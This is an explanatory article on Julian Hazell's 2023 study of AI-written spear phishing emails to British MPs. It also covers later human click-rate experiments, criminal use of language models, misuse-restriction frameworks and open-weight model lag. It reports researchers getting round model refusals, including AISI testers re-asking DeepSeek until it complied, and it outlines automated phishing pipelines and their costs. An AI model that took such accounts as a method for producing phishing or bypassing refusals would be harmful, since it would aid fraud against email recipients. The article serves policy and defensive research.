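# Julian Hazell on AI-written spear phishing, misuse safeguards and AI governance grantmaking

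## Who is Julian Hazell, and why did he study spear phishing?

Julian Hazell is a researcher and grantmaker in AI governance, which covers the rules, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. People in that field know him mainly for his paper *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models* (2023) and his grantmaking. For the paper, he used commercial AI systems to generate a personalised scam email for each of more than 600 British Members of Parliament, at a fraction of a cent per email. He then spent two and a half years finding and recommending AI governance projects for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, to fund. He and the policy researcher Markus Anderljung also published a framework in March 2023 for deciding when the risk of misuse justifies restricting what an AI system can do.

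### Career

Hazell took a degree in economics at McGill University in Montreal and a master's in the social science of the internet at the Oxford Internet Institute. He worked in charity before moving to AI. His Open Philanthropy staff profile lists Giving What We Can first among his jobs. He worked on content and research there, and the organisation asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. His posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers, show roughly when his focus changed. In June 2021 he was posting Giving What We Can articles on whether money buys happiness and whether to give in public, and in April 2022 he was still asking readers what the organisation should write about. By February 2023 he was writing about China's standing as an AI power, and a month later he posted a long plain-language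 case for taking AI risk seriously.

In between, he worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, first as a summer research fellow and then as a research assistant on its policy team. He wrote the phishing study during this period, in early 2023, and listed both GovAI and the Oxford Internet Institute as his affiliations. The current version is dated December 2023, after he had changed jobs.

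Hazell joined Open Philanthropy as a program associate in August 2023. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) writes that he took the job because he wanted to work on AI safety and it was the only such job open to him. He rose to Senior Program Associate on the AI governance and policy team. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving while he was there, in November 2025 according to a wiki entry on *Holden Karnofsky*, who used to direct its AI giving. According to Coefficient Giving's staff profile *Julian Hazell*, he led investigations of possible grants in areas ranging from legal research to tests of what AI systems can do.

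On 30 March 2026 Hazell wrote that he had left that job a few weeks earlier and would soon join Astralis Foundation to work on its grantmaking strategy. Its job advert *AI Governance Fund Lead* describes Astralis as a European-based foundation with several donors. Later that year, he and Oscar Delaney drafted Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals on what countries other than the United States and China can do to make AI safer. The deadline was 23 October 2026. Anderljung is one of its advisers.

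### Phishing, and the systems that can write it

Phishing means tricking people into giving away a password, opening a harmful attachment or sending money, using a message that appears to come from someone they trust. It is a form of social engineering, in which the attacker manipulates a person instead of attacking a machine. Most phishing is crude. A sender might email the same warning about a blocked bank account to a million addresses, counting on the few recipients who use that bank and aren't paying attention.

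In spear phishing, the attacker tailors each message to its recipient. The message might mention a project the recipient worked on, come from what looks like a colleague's address, and ask for something that colleague would plausibly ask for. Hazell divides an attack into collect, contact and compromise stages, a division he takes from earlier work on social media. The attacker gathers facts about the target, writes and sends the message, and then uses whatever the target gave away or opened to get into the target's system. A successful attack can do a lot of damage. In 2014, hackers linked to the North Korean government reached sensitive data at Sony by spear phishing its executives. Hazell puts the cost to the company at $70 million to $100 million. In 2016, Russian hackers used a phishing message to break into the private email account of the chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign.

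A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that can write, answer questions and produce computer code. Its developer trains it by having it repeatedly predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in an enormous quantity of text. Each wrong guess leads to a small adjustment of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A model that gets very good at this task can also summarise a biography or write a polite letter to a politician. Nobody has to teach it phishing separately, because writing a persuasive fraudulent email takes the same skill as writing a persuasive honest one. Hazell therefore doubts that developers could remove the ability by filtering the training text. He asks how anyone would choose what to take out so that the model could no longer write spear phishing emails but could still write honest ones well.

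Developers therefore rely on safeguards, which are measures to prevent misuse (the intentional use of AI to cause harm). The most familiar safeguard is training the model to refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which follows the first round of training, people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they rated highly. If the raters prefer a refusal when someone asks for a scam email, the model learns to refuse. But the model has only the text of the request to show what the user intends. Someone who asks outright for a spear phishing email reveals their intent, but someone who asks for a warm, well-informed note inviting a named person to open an attached report could be a fraudster, a charity or a sales department, and the finished email might be the same for all three.

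Another safeguard is structured access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it through a controlled service, such as a chat website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Because every request goes through the developer's computers, the developer can screen requests, suspend an account, or help the police trace a message to the customer who generated it. The developer can do none of this with an open-weight model (Hazell's paper says "open-source"), because anyone can download the parameters, run the model in private, and train it further on examples of whatever they want it to do, including fraud. Further training can also remove the model's refusals, so they offer little protection.

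### What a tailored message used to cost

Tailored messages work better than uniform ones, but criminals mostly sent uniform ones because tailoring requires somebody to read up on each target and write to them individually. Hazell takes his account of the economics from Cormac Herley, a security researcher who published *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* in 2010. Herley distinguished scalable attacks, such as ordinary phishing, whose total cost hardly changes with the number of people attacked, from non-scalable attacks, such as spear phishing done by hand, which take some effort for every target. Because a few people hold a great deal of wealth and power and most hold little, an attacker who must put effort into each target does best to go after the richest and most powerful and ignore everyone else.

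The rule behind this is short. If *p* is the chance that a message succeeds, *v* is what the attacker gains when it does, and *c* is the cost of researching and writing to one target, then a person is worth attacking only when

*p* × *v* > *c*.

In an invented population of a million people, the richest person would yield $1 million to a successful attacker, the second richest $500,000, the third about $333,000, and so on down to $1 for the last. If one tailored message in a hundred succeeds, and an hour of research and writing costs $20 per target, the attacker breaks even on people who would yield $2,000. Only 500 people would yield that much. If the cost falls to 2 cents, the break-even point drops to $2, and 500,000 people are worth attacking.

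The attacker spends $10,000 in both cases. At $20 a target, this yields about five victims and $68,000 in expected takings. At 2 cents a target, it yields about 5,000 victims and $137,000. The takings only double because most of the wealth belongs to the richest people, but the number of victims rises a thousandfold, and nearly all of the new victims are people no one would have bothered to research before. The exact figures depend on how unequal the population is, but cheaper tailoring increases the number of victims more than the attacker's takings, at least while the success rate stays the same.

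The example also overstates the effect of AI, because it counts research and writing as the attacker's only cost. Real attackers also need email accounts that spam filters have not yet blocked and a way to turn stolen passwords into money. If these cost 50 cents per target, cutting the cost of writing from $20 to 2 cents brings the total down to 52 cents. About 19,000 people are then worth attacking, which is far more than 500 but far fewer than half a million. The effect of cheaper text on phishing therefore depends on how much of the original cost went to writing.

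Hazell claims that LLMs have narrowed the difference in effort between phishing and spear phishing, which could make it economical to send customised attacks to many more people than just the most desirable targets. In Herley's terms, a non-scalable attack would become more like a scalable one.

### Warnings before 2023

Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors had already forecast that AI would automate social engineering in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a widely cited report published in February 2018. By Hazell's account, they expected attackers to produce emails, links and attachments for each individual target in numbers that no human staff could match. They also expected messages that copied the style of a target's friends, colleagues or constituents, and thought AI might eventually imitate people well enough to give even experts trouble.

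John Seymour and Philip Tully had already built SNAP_R, a program that wrote phishing posts for Twitter aimed at particular users. It combined a clustering algorithm, which groups similar items, with a long short-term memory network. This type of neural network is older than the design used in today's LLMs, and it processes text in order and keeps some memory of earlier words. In a small experiment, SNAP_R produced tweets six times faster than a human did, and readers clicked on the links at a similar rate.

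In the invented example, a sixfold gain in speed cuts the cost per target from $20 to about $3.33. This raises the number of people worth attacking from 500 to 3,000, still far short of the 500,000 worth attacking at 2 cents each. These figures leave out the cost of building the program, and Hazell stresses that SNAP_R took considerable expertise to develop. It could also write only basic tweets, which are an easy test because they are short and their readers are used to bad grammar and strange links from strangers. An email that persuades a politician to open an attachment has to stay coherent for several paragraphs and get its facts right. Hazell calls the results modest and probably unscalable, and treats them as an early sign of what might come.

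Five years later much of the difficulty had gone. The older systems took time, money and skill to set up, wrote unconvincing prose and did not transfer well from one task to another. From late 2022 anybody could open an account with OpenAI and use a general-purpose model that wrote fluent English on request. In the safety document it published with GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI noted that the new model was better than its predecessors at helping with social engineering. The next month the security company Darktrace reported that novel social engineering attacks on its customers had risen by 135% between January and February 2023, and its researchers attributed the rise to ChatGPT and similar chatbots. This is weak evidence that chatbots caused the rise, because it covers a single month, it comes from a firm that sells protection against such attacks, and the spread of chatbots at the time does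 not show that the attackers were using them.

Hazell thought the earlier warnings were often too abstract. The claim that AI will make tailored attacks cheap doesn't specify how cheap, with which models, or how much the attacker would need to know. He was also working on policy for the same problem. His framework with Anderljung depends on weighing the harm a restriction would block against the legitimate use it would block, which is difficult for phishing because honest and dishonest requests look so alike. So he set out to run the early steps of a campaign himself. He had no formal background in cybersecurity, which made him a reasonable stand-in for the low-skilled attacker he had in mind, though he knew language models better than most people did in early 2023.

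## What did the 2023 paper show, and has it held up?

Hazell started from the Wikipedia pages of every British MP elected in 2019. GPT-4 wrote a short program to download them, and GPT-3.5, a cheaper OpenAI model, summarized each page as a biography with details such as the MP's constituency, party and interests. He then had the models use the biographies to write an email to each MP. In the samples he prints, an invented constituent asks the MP to open an attached report. He easily got round the models' refusals. Despite having no security training, he went from designing the prompt to having hundreds of finished emails in a few hours.

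Hazell compared emails that several models wrote to one MP. GPT-3, released in 2020, wrote one that could have gone to anyone in Parliament, and GPT-3.5's was still rather vague. GPT-4 mentioned the MP's earlier career and family background, and tailored the message to the MP's politics. Hazell also tried a 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight model LLaMA. At a glance, he thought its email was about as good as GPT-3.5's, but its output varied more, and some of it was irrelevant.

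Sample emails from Anthropic's Claude appear only in an appendix, where Hazell gives the cost and approximate time of one sample email per model. Each model had a different target and task, so the samples are illustrations rather than a controlled comparison. The last column below multiplies his figures by a thousand.

| Model | Cost per email | Time per email | 1,000 emails, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
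| GPT-3 | under 1 cent | 2 seconds | under $10, 33 minutes |
| Claude Instant | under 1 cent | 3 seconds | under $10, 50 minutes |
| Claude-v1 | 1 cent | 7 seconds | $10, 1 hour 57 minutes |
| GPT-3.5 | under 1 cent | 14 seconds | under $10, 3 hours 53 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 2 cents | 40 seconds | $20, 11 hours 7 minutes |

Hazell claims that a hacker using Claude could generate 1,000 spear phishing emails for $10 in under two hours. The arithmetic is correct, at about 1 hour and 57 minutes. But Claude wrote the sample email from a few sentences of instruction, with no biography of the target, so the $10 covers writing the emails and not researching the targets. The time hardly matters, since an attacker can send the model many requests at once.

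The other well-known figure, a fraction of a cent per MP, applies to GPT-3.5. The abstract mentions both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but GPT-4 cost 2 cents or more per email. In a June 2023 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hazell named only GPT-3.5 as the model behind the 600 emails, which took 14 seconds each on average. He found GPT-3.5 vague, and the email that impressed him came from GPT-4. Both prices are tiny compared with the cost of an hour of a person's time.

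### What Hazell did not test

Hazell does not report sending any of the emails or testing them on recipients. He calls them realistic based on his own reading, and concedes that parts are exaggerated or contrived. He also did not compare them with emails written by a person, so the paper doesn't show how much quality an attacker would lose by using AI to write them.

MPs were also a convenient choice. Each has a long public biography in a standard place, which makes the research stage about as easy as it can be. But an attacker would already have found MPs worth an hour's work. Hazell's economic argument, which he takes from Herley, is about less valuable targets, most of whom have no Wikipedia page. The experiment is good evidence that the writing had become cheap, but it provides very little evidence about whether a machine can find out enough about an ordinary office worker.

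Hazell toned down the paper after first posting it in May 2023 as *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Effectively Scale Spear Phishing Campaigns*. The December version is titled *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*. In the May abstract, he wrote that his findings "reveal" that the messages are realistic and cost-effective, and that advanced models make criminals more efficient at both research and writing. In December, he wrote that the findings "provide some evidence" of realism and low cost, and claimed only that the models help write the emails. The later wording fits the study much better, because he hadn't tested the emails on recipients.

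### Two experiments on people

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues reported the first good test of fully automated spear phishing on human recipients in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, published in a journal in February 2026. They built a tool that searched the web for a named person, wrote a profile, and composed and sent an email based on it. The tool used GPT-4o to search and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write. The profile was accurate and complete enough to use in 88% of cases, and in 4% the tool had found the wrong person.

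They recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, with a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field, and expected "targeted marketing emails". The team split them at random into four groups and counted who clicked the link:

- 12% of those who got an adapted piece of ordinary spam (the control group);
- 54% of those who got an email designed by human experts;
- 54% of those who got a fully automated email;
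- 56% of those who got an automated email that a person had checked and could correct.

The gap between spam and the rest is too wide to be luck. The tie between machine and expert is much less certain. With about 25 people in each group, a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 35% to 71%. The experts also wrote a less personal email than the machine did, inviting people to a research project broad enough to suit many fields. By accident, 11 of the 24 expert emails displayed their link in an expanded form, and 72% of the people who received those clicked, compared with about five of the other 13, or 38%. So the machine matched a good semi-personal template that seems to have benefited from a formatting error. The experiment can't show whether the machine could match an expert who wrote to each person individually.

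Its evidence on labour is firmer, though two of the researchers timed themselves on only four targets. Researching and writing one email by hand took about 34 minutes. Checking and correcting the tool's work took under three minutes, and running it with no checks cost about 4 cents per email. An earlier experiment from Heiding's group, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), had 112 participants. Click rates reached 44% for emails by GPT-4 and 79% for emails that people had designed around psychological tricks, so AI-written emails seem to have caught up a good deal in about a year.

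Heiding and colleagues then estimated what an attacker would earn. With *n* emails an hour, the profit per hour is

*n* × (*m* × *p* × *q* − *C*) − *w*,

where *m* is the money from one successful attack, *p* the chance of a click, *q* the chance that a click turns into money, *C* the fixed cost of an email, and *w* the hourly wage the attacker gives up. They set *m* at $136, *q* at 2.35% in the middle case and *w* at $2.25, a global average. The automated tool needs about a minute of the attacker's time per email, which gives 60 emails an hour and a profit of $98. An expert manages two an hour and makes $1.20. Each email brings in the same revenue in both cases, about $1.70, so nearly the whole difference comes from time. After paying an estimated $16,120 to develop the tool, the attacker breaks even at about 9,900 targets.

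The weak point is *q*, the share of clicks on a phishing link that end in a theft. Nobody had a credible figure for it, so the team used the rate at which visitors to legitimate shopping and business websites become customers. At their low value, 0.6%, the break-even point rises to nearly 46,000 targets. They also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a study by Mazal Bethany and others, gives some evidence of what happens after the click. In a test inside a large organisation, 87 of 684 people who received LLM-written emails clicked, and 35 went on to enter data. Those emails did about as well as ones written by people, but none was tailored to its recipient, and an attacker who steals a password still has to turn it into money.

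Heiding's team also tested whether LLMs could detect phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how suspicious each of 381 emails was, and caught about 97% of the phishing with no false alarms. But only 18 of the emails were legitimate, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which is too high for an office email filter. Most of the phishing came from the team's own tool and prompt template, and Claude caught only 81% of everyday phishing from other sources. GPT-4o did far worse, flagging 15% of the AI-written emails that the team had sent to real people.

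Czybik, Kouam and colleagues later ran a much larger experiment, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026 as *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They worked with the Technical University of Braunschweig, which already sent its staff fake phishing emails as training. Given only an email address, their program ran a web search, read the first five results, wrote a profile, picked a plausible outside sender and composed a message. They used small open-weight models on their own hardware because they assumed a careful criminal would avoid a service that keeps records.

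This design addresses the weakness in Hazell's choice of MPs. Just over half of the employees (4,010 of 7,741) had some public information linked to their address, so the system could write tailored emails to many ordinary people, though not to everyone. A university also puts more about its staff online than most employers do. Each email took about 45 seconds on a single graphics processor, which would cost an attacker about 3 cents at a rental price of $2 an hour. That is in line with Hazell's figures but, unlike his, it includes the research on each target.

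About 10.0% of the people who got an automated personal email clicked, against 3.7% for a generic email written by an LLM and 4.1% for a generic one written by a person. Czybik and colleagues conclude from this that personalisation almost triples the click rate. But most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information, who were less likely to click. The team also sent generic emails to 600 people with public information, of whom 6.0% clicked on the LLM's version and 4.7% on the human one. Compared with those rates, the click rate for personal emails is closer to double. The human-written generic email was also a password-reset message much like those in the university's earlier training, so some staff may have recognised the trick.

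For comparison, a senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote 100 personal emails by hand, spending seven minutes per person on research and writing. Of the 99 people who received one, 24 clicked, more than double the automated rate. This sample is also small, but the difference is statistically significant.

In both experiments, automated personal emails beat generic ones and cost a few cents. The results differ on how often people fell for them (54% in Heiding's, 10% in Braunschweig) and on whether the machine equalled a skilled human. Most of this difference probably comes from the set-up. Heiding's volunteers had signed up to receive emails and had supplied the facts that made them easy to look up. The Braunschweig staff had been warned that a phishing exercise was coming and told to delete anything suspicious. Heiding's experiment also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models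 of 2024, while nothing in the Braunschweig system had more than 14 billion parameters, and ChatGPT wrote noticeably better profiles in a small side trial. The human competitor in Braunschweig wrote to each person individually, which Heiding's experts had not done.

10% is the better starting point for estimating what an attacker would meet in an ordinary workplace, though it may be low given the warning and the small models. Using it in Heiding's profit formula, with everything else unchanged, cuts the hourly profit from $98 to about $14 and raises the break-even point from about 9,900 targets to about 70,000. Automated spear phishing would still pay for someone who could otherwise earn $2.25 an hour, but not for someone who could earn the average American wage.

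One result from Braunschweig bears on the MPs, for whom Hazell had detailed biographies. Of the people with the most public information, 6.3% clicked, compared with more than 12% of those with little or a moderate amount. Czybik and colleagues think the models handled large amounts of information poorly, paraphrasing until the personal details faded. But their measurements of this show small differences, and prominent people may just be warier or get more unsolicited invitations. At least with small models, a more detailed biography did not produce a more effective email.

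Neither study used models as capable as those of late 2026, so automated emails might well reach the human rate of 24%. Nobody has yet repeated the Braunschweig experiment with current models.

### Do criminals work this way?

Criminals use LLMs to write email. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks estimated how much of the malicious email in Barracuda's data was written by a model. Columbia Engineering puts the share at more than half for spam. For business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment, it was about 14% in April 2025. This category is the closest to spear phishing. According to the lead author, attackers were mainly using AI to fix typos and grammar, and had not changed their strategy. That is ordinary mass mailing with better English, whereas Hazell had predicted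 a personal message for each of a very large number of people.

OpenAI's reports on the accounts it has banned give a similar impression. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a pattern of offenders fitting AI into their existing work rather than building new operations around it. The company banned accounts that used ChatGPT to support phishing and whose activity overlapped with that of known hacking groups. In *Cyber Operation* (2025), it judged this activity consistent with the needs of Chinese intelligence. Fraud networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria used ChatGPT for scripts, translation and conversations with victims. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case closer to automation. A network in Cambodia posed as a dating agency to trap young men in Indonesia, and combined typed ChatGPT requests with a chatbot that ran by itself,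 which the company called an unusual combination.

OpenAI can see only its own customers' activity. An attacker who followed the Braunschweig method would run an open-weight model privately, and so would not appear in such a report.

The most sceptical evidence comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. It found plenty of interest in generative AI but very little disruption. The people who benefited from AI coding tools were mostly skilled already. Beginners got little out of them because lack of code had not been holding them back; ready-made scripts already did what they needed. This counts against one part of Hazell's argument, that LLMs had plausibly lowered the barrier for unskilled attackers, which he had supported by coaxing a rudimentary piece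 of malware out of GPT-4.

His claim about emails has held up better. The AI-driven changes that Hughes and colleagues did find in how criminals operate were mainly in running bots and in producing approach emails and other social fraud. They describe this as an intensification of existing business, not a break with it. They also found encouraging signs that the safeguards on mainstream models limit new kinds of harm. That seems to conflict with how easily Hazell and Heiding's team got their emails written, but both may be true. A safeguard that fails against a patient researcher can still deter a criminal who has easier options, and a request for a polite email is about the hardest kind to recognise as criminal.

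The study covers the forum underground but not organised crime groups or state hackers, who have more reason to choose specific targets. It suggests why cheap text has changed less than Hazell expected. For many criminal businesses, the hard part of growing is dull administrative work, such as cashing out and dealing with customers, while police and service providers try to disrupt them. In terms of the earlier break-even sums, most of their costs come from work other than writing.

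It is even harder to establish whether people have lost more money as a result. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI figures showing that reports of phishing rose by more than 200% between 2019 and 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so most of that period had passed before criminals could use it, and the count does not separate personal emails from generic ones or AI-written emails from human-written ones. Czybik and colleagues cite a Barracuda figure that spear phishing made up 0.1% of phishing emails but was linked to 66% of data breaches. If that is right, a modest rise in personal emails could do a lot of damage. But Barracuda is a security vendor, and its figure dates from 2023, when people still wrote most such emails and chose their targets carefully. There is no reason to think that a 3-cent email to a stranger does as much harm. Measuring the added harm would require comparing what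 victims lose to automated personal emails with what the same criminals would have taken without them, and none of these studies includes that comparison.

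## When did Hazell think restricting AI is justified?

Two months before first posting the phishing study, Hazell co-wrote a framework for deciding what to do about such risks. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) argue that preventing some misuses will require restricting AI capabilities, but that such restrictions are blunt and other measures often work better.

They start from the steps that lead from an AI system to a victim, which they call the Misuse Chain. Society can intervene at three stages:

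- **Capabilities.** A developer or government can change what AI systems can do or who may use them. Stability AI, for instance, removed explicit pictures from the training data of its image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0. This stage also covers the other things a wrongdoer needs, such as chemicals or social media accounts that look genuine.
- **Harm.** Once someone has misused a system, others can limit the damage. A social media company can label a fake picture or show it to fewer people.
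- **Response.** Governments can punish the culprit or change who pays. American law lets cardholders dispute fraudulent charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer intervening at the two later stages, because people acting then know more. A developer can't tell whether someone asking how to break into a network is a criminal or a security consultant, but the police can find out what that person did with the answer. Some measures at the capabilities stage, such as keeping records that let the police trace a message, are mainly meant to help at the later stages.

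### Weighing misuse against use

Almost any restriction blocks some honest use along with the misuse. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they measure it by multiplying two ratios:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio, where

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use), and

Targetedness Ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use).

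If the result is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents outweighs the value it destroys. In their prose, they invert the Targetedness Ratio, defining it as the percentage fall in the value of use divided by the percentage fall in harm. They evidently meant the equation, because under the prose definition a better restriction would score lower, which contradicts their later remark that restrictions with little effect on honest use have a high ratio.

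Suppose people misuse a model 1,000 times a year, doing $500 of harm each time, and use it honestly a million times, gaining $1 each time. The harm is $500,000 and the benefit is $1 million, so the Value Ratio is 0.5. A filter then stops 60% of the misuses and 2% of the honest uses, and nobody gets around it. Its Targetedness Ratio is 60 ÷ 2, or 30, and the product of the two ratios is 15. This equals the $300,000 of harm prevented divided by the $20,000 of benefit lost.

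So a filter can be well worth having even when a model does twice as much good as harm. It will still annoy people, because this one blocks 20,000 honest requests to stop 600 dishonest ones, which means about 97% of the requests it refuses are honest.

The formula leaves out fixed costs. The filter's net benefit is $280,000 a year, so if it cost $300,000 a year to run, society would be better off without it despite the score of 15. The formula also leaves out attackers' learning. If half of the people the filter stops get around it by rewording their requests, the harm prevented falls to $150,000 and the score to 7.5, and it could keep falling. For this reason, Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers keep their detection methods secret, as tax authorities do. Averages are another problem, because the misuses the filter misses may be the worst ones. A filter that stops 600 amateurs but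 misses the few professionals has prevented much less than 60% of the harm.

Most importantly, nobody has the numbers the formula needs. Anderljung and Hazell leave estimating them to future research, and even the harm that AI adds to phishing is still unknown. The formula is more useful for checking an argument than for settling it. For example, anyone who proposes a filter because it would stop most scams also has to say how many legitimate requests it would block.

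### Three conditions and three cases

Since they can't calculate the tradeoff, Anderljung and Hazell give three conditions that favour restricting capabilities:

1. Measures at the other stages don't work well enough. Defending against a nuclear weapon is very hard, and relying on the threat of retaliation is dangerous, so governments try to keep other countries from getting one.
2. The potential harm is large. It may exceed the benefits, as with DeepNude, an app that removed people's clothes in photographs. Or it may be so severe that a carefully targeted restriction is worth a high fixed cost, even if the honest uses are worth more overall.
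3. A targeted restriction is available that leaves honest users mostly alone.

In their abstract they seem to require all three, while in the body of the paper each one merely strengthens the case.

Toxic chemicals meet the first two conditions most clearly. In 2021, two researchers took a drug discovery program that normally avoids toxic molecules and changed it to search for them. Within hours it had listed over 40,000, some predicted to be more toxic than known nerve agents. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such programs only through an API that withholds the most toxic results unless a researcher has approval. A determined attacker could still build a similar program, because the two researchers used public data and software. Anderljung and Hazell reply that reducing the number of people who can do harm still helps, and they think controls on chemicals and on the companies that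 synthesise them probably matter more.

Harmful images are a less clear case, because request filters block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. A filter might refuse a request that mentions "breast stroke" but allow one for a horse lying in red liquid. Anderljung and Hazell expect such filters to block more harmless requests than harmful ones. They prefer invisible watermarks, which hardly affect honest users and help social media companies recognise AI-generated pictures.

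Phishing is the hardest of the three. Because a scam email and a marketing email can be identical, a filter that checks only the text will stop about the same share of each. The Targetedness Ratio is then about 1, so the filter is worthwhile only if the Value Ratio is above 1. The harm from fraud would have to outweigh all that honest people gain from having a model write their emails, which is very unlikely.

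Anderljung and Hazell introduce phishing as a case where targeted restrictions on capabilities are warranted. In their discussion of phishing, however, they write only that some restrictions "may still be warranted" and that the most effective measures may be ones that limit the harm.

### Hazell's remedies for phishing

In the phishing paper, Hazell proposes controlling access to the model and defending the recipient's inbox. He doubts that changing the model itself, through trained refusals or filtered training data, would work.

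His version of structured access relies on monitoring. A small model sorts incoming requests by risk and passes the suspicious ones to a more capable model, which checks them for malicious activity and flags users who seem to be breaking the rules. This can work better than a refusal because the provider sees more than one request. A single letter from a constituent looks innocent, but the provider can notice when one account writes as hundreds of different constituents, each with a report attached, and suspend it without affecting other customers. An attacker can respond by spreading the work over many accounts, and honest customers lose some privacy to the monitoring.

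An LLM could also check incoming email. It could compare a message with the sender's earlier ones, detect a change in style, or spot an address such as "gooogle.com". The check doesn't depend on whether a machine wrote the message, so it can also catch emails written by open-weight models, which no provider monitors. But a filter like this is only useful if it rarely flags legitimate email, and Heiding's detection test included too few legitimate messages to show that. Comparing a message with earlier ones also doesn't help when the sender has never written before, as with Hazell's invented constituents.

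Failing to catch a phishing email may also be getting more dangerous. According to an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The attacks worked against six Firefox releases, cost about $1,000 each, and needed only one click from the victim. Installing software updates promptly and other ordinary security measures therefore matter as much as the email filter.

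### How far behind are open-weight models?

Structured access can't stop a criminal who downloads a model and runs it privately. Hazell accepted this, but thought structured access still had merit as long as the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones was "non-trivial". In late 2026 the gap is about three to seven months on most estimates.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so the gap hasn't been closing steadily. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private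 ones, which suggests that public tests understate the lag.

Hacking ability matters more for misuse than general ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on hacking, and about six months behind overall. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) report that lag for the newer GLM-5.3.

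The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party are more alarmed. In a joint report that November, their Republican chairs said that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity. They cited an unnamed American AI company's finding that Z.ai's latest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed model that five months earlier had been judged too dangerous for general release. This is one company's result on one skill, and that company has an interest in warning about a Chinese rival. Even so, the implied five-month gap is only a month or two shorter than Lee and Barry's estimate.

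Hazell's condition therefore still holds, but restricting access doesn't help much against phishing. Criminals only need a freely available model that writes well enough, however much better the closed ones are, and the small models in the Braunschweig experiment already did. Restricting the best closed models can deny criminals only the extra success those models would bring.

For more dangerous abilities, such as finding unknown security flaws, AISI says the gap gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. Safeguards are weak once a model is public. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times. The House committees estimated that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's model would cost a few thousand dollars.

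### Should governments restrict open-weight models?

In the phishing paper, Hazell saw little evidence that open-weight models could cause significant harm through cybercrime at scale. He thought policymakers should not necessarily rush to regulate these models before understanding the potential for misuse, but he also wanted policymakers to anticipate new risks before serious harm occurred.

In September 2023 he was one of more than 20 co-authors of a GovAI report on the subject. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept that sharing software openly has done far more good than harm. They argue that AI is different because users can remove a model's safeguards, flaws are hard to fix, and a developer can't recall a model after releasing it. They make five recommendations:

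1. Developers and governments should recognise that some models will be too risky to open-source, at least at first.
2. Developers should assess the risks before deciding, including what people could do by training the model further.
3. They should consider alternatives, such as releasing a model in stages or giving researchers special access.
4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should agree on which parts of a model are safe to release.
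5. Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, for instance through licensing, liability or fines.

This is compatible with Hazell's caution, since Seger and colleagues thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the most dangerous level. But they state that co-authors need not endorse every claim, so Hazell may not agree with all the recommendations.

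The dispute intensified in July 2026 when Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). As American officials considered restrictions, Nvidia organised an open letter, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google, Meta, OpenAI and many other companies also signed it.

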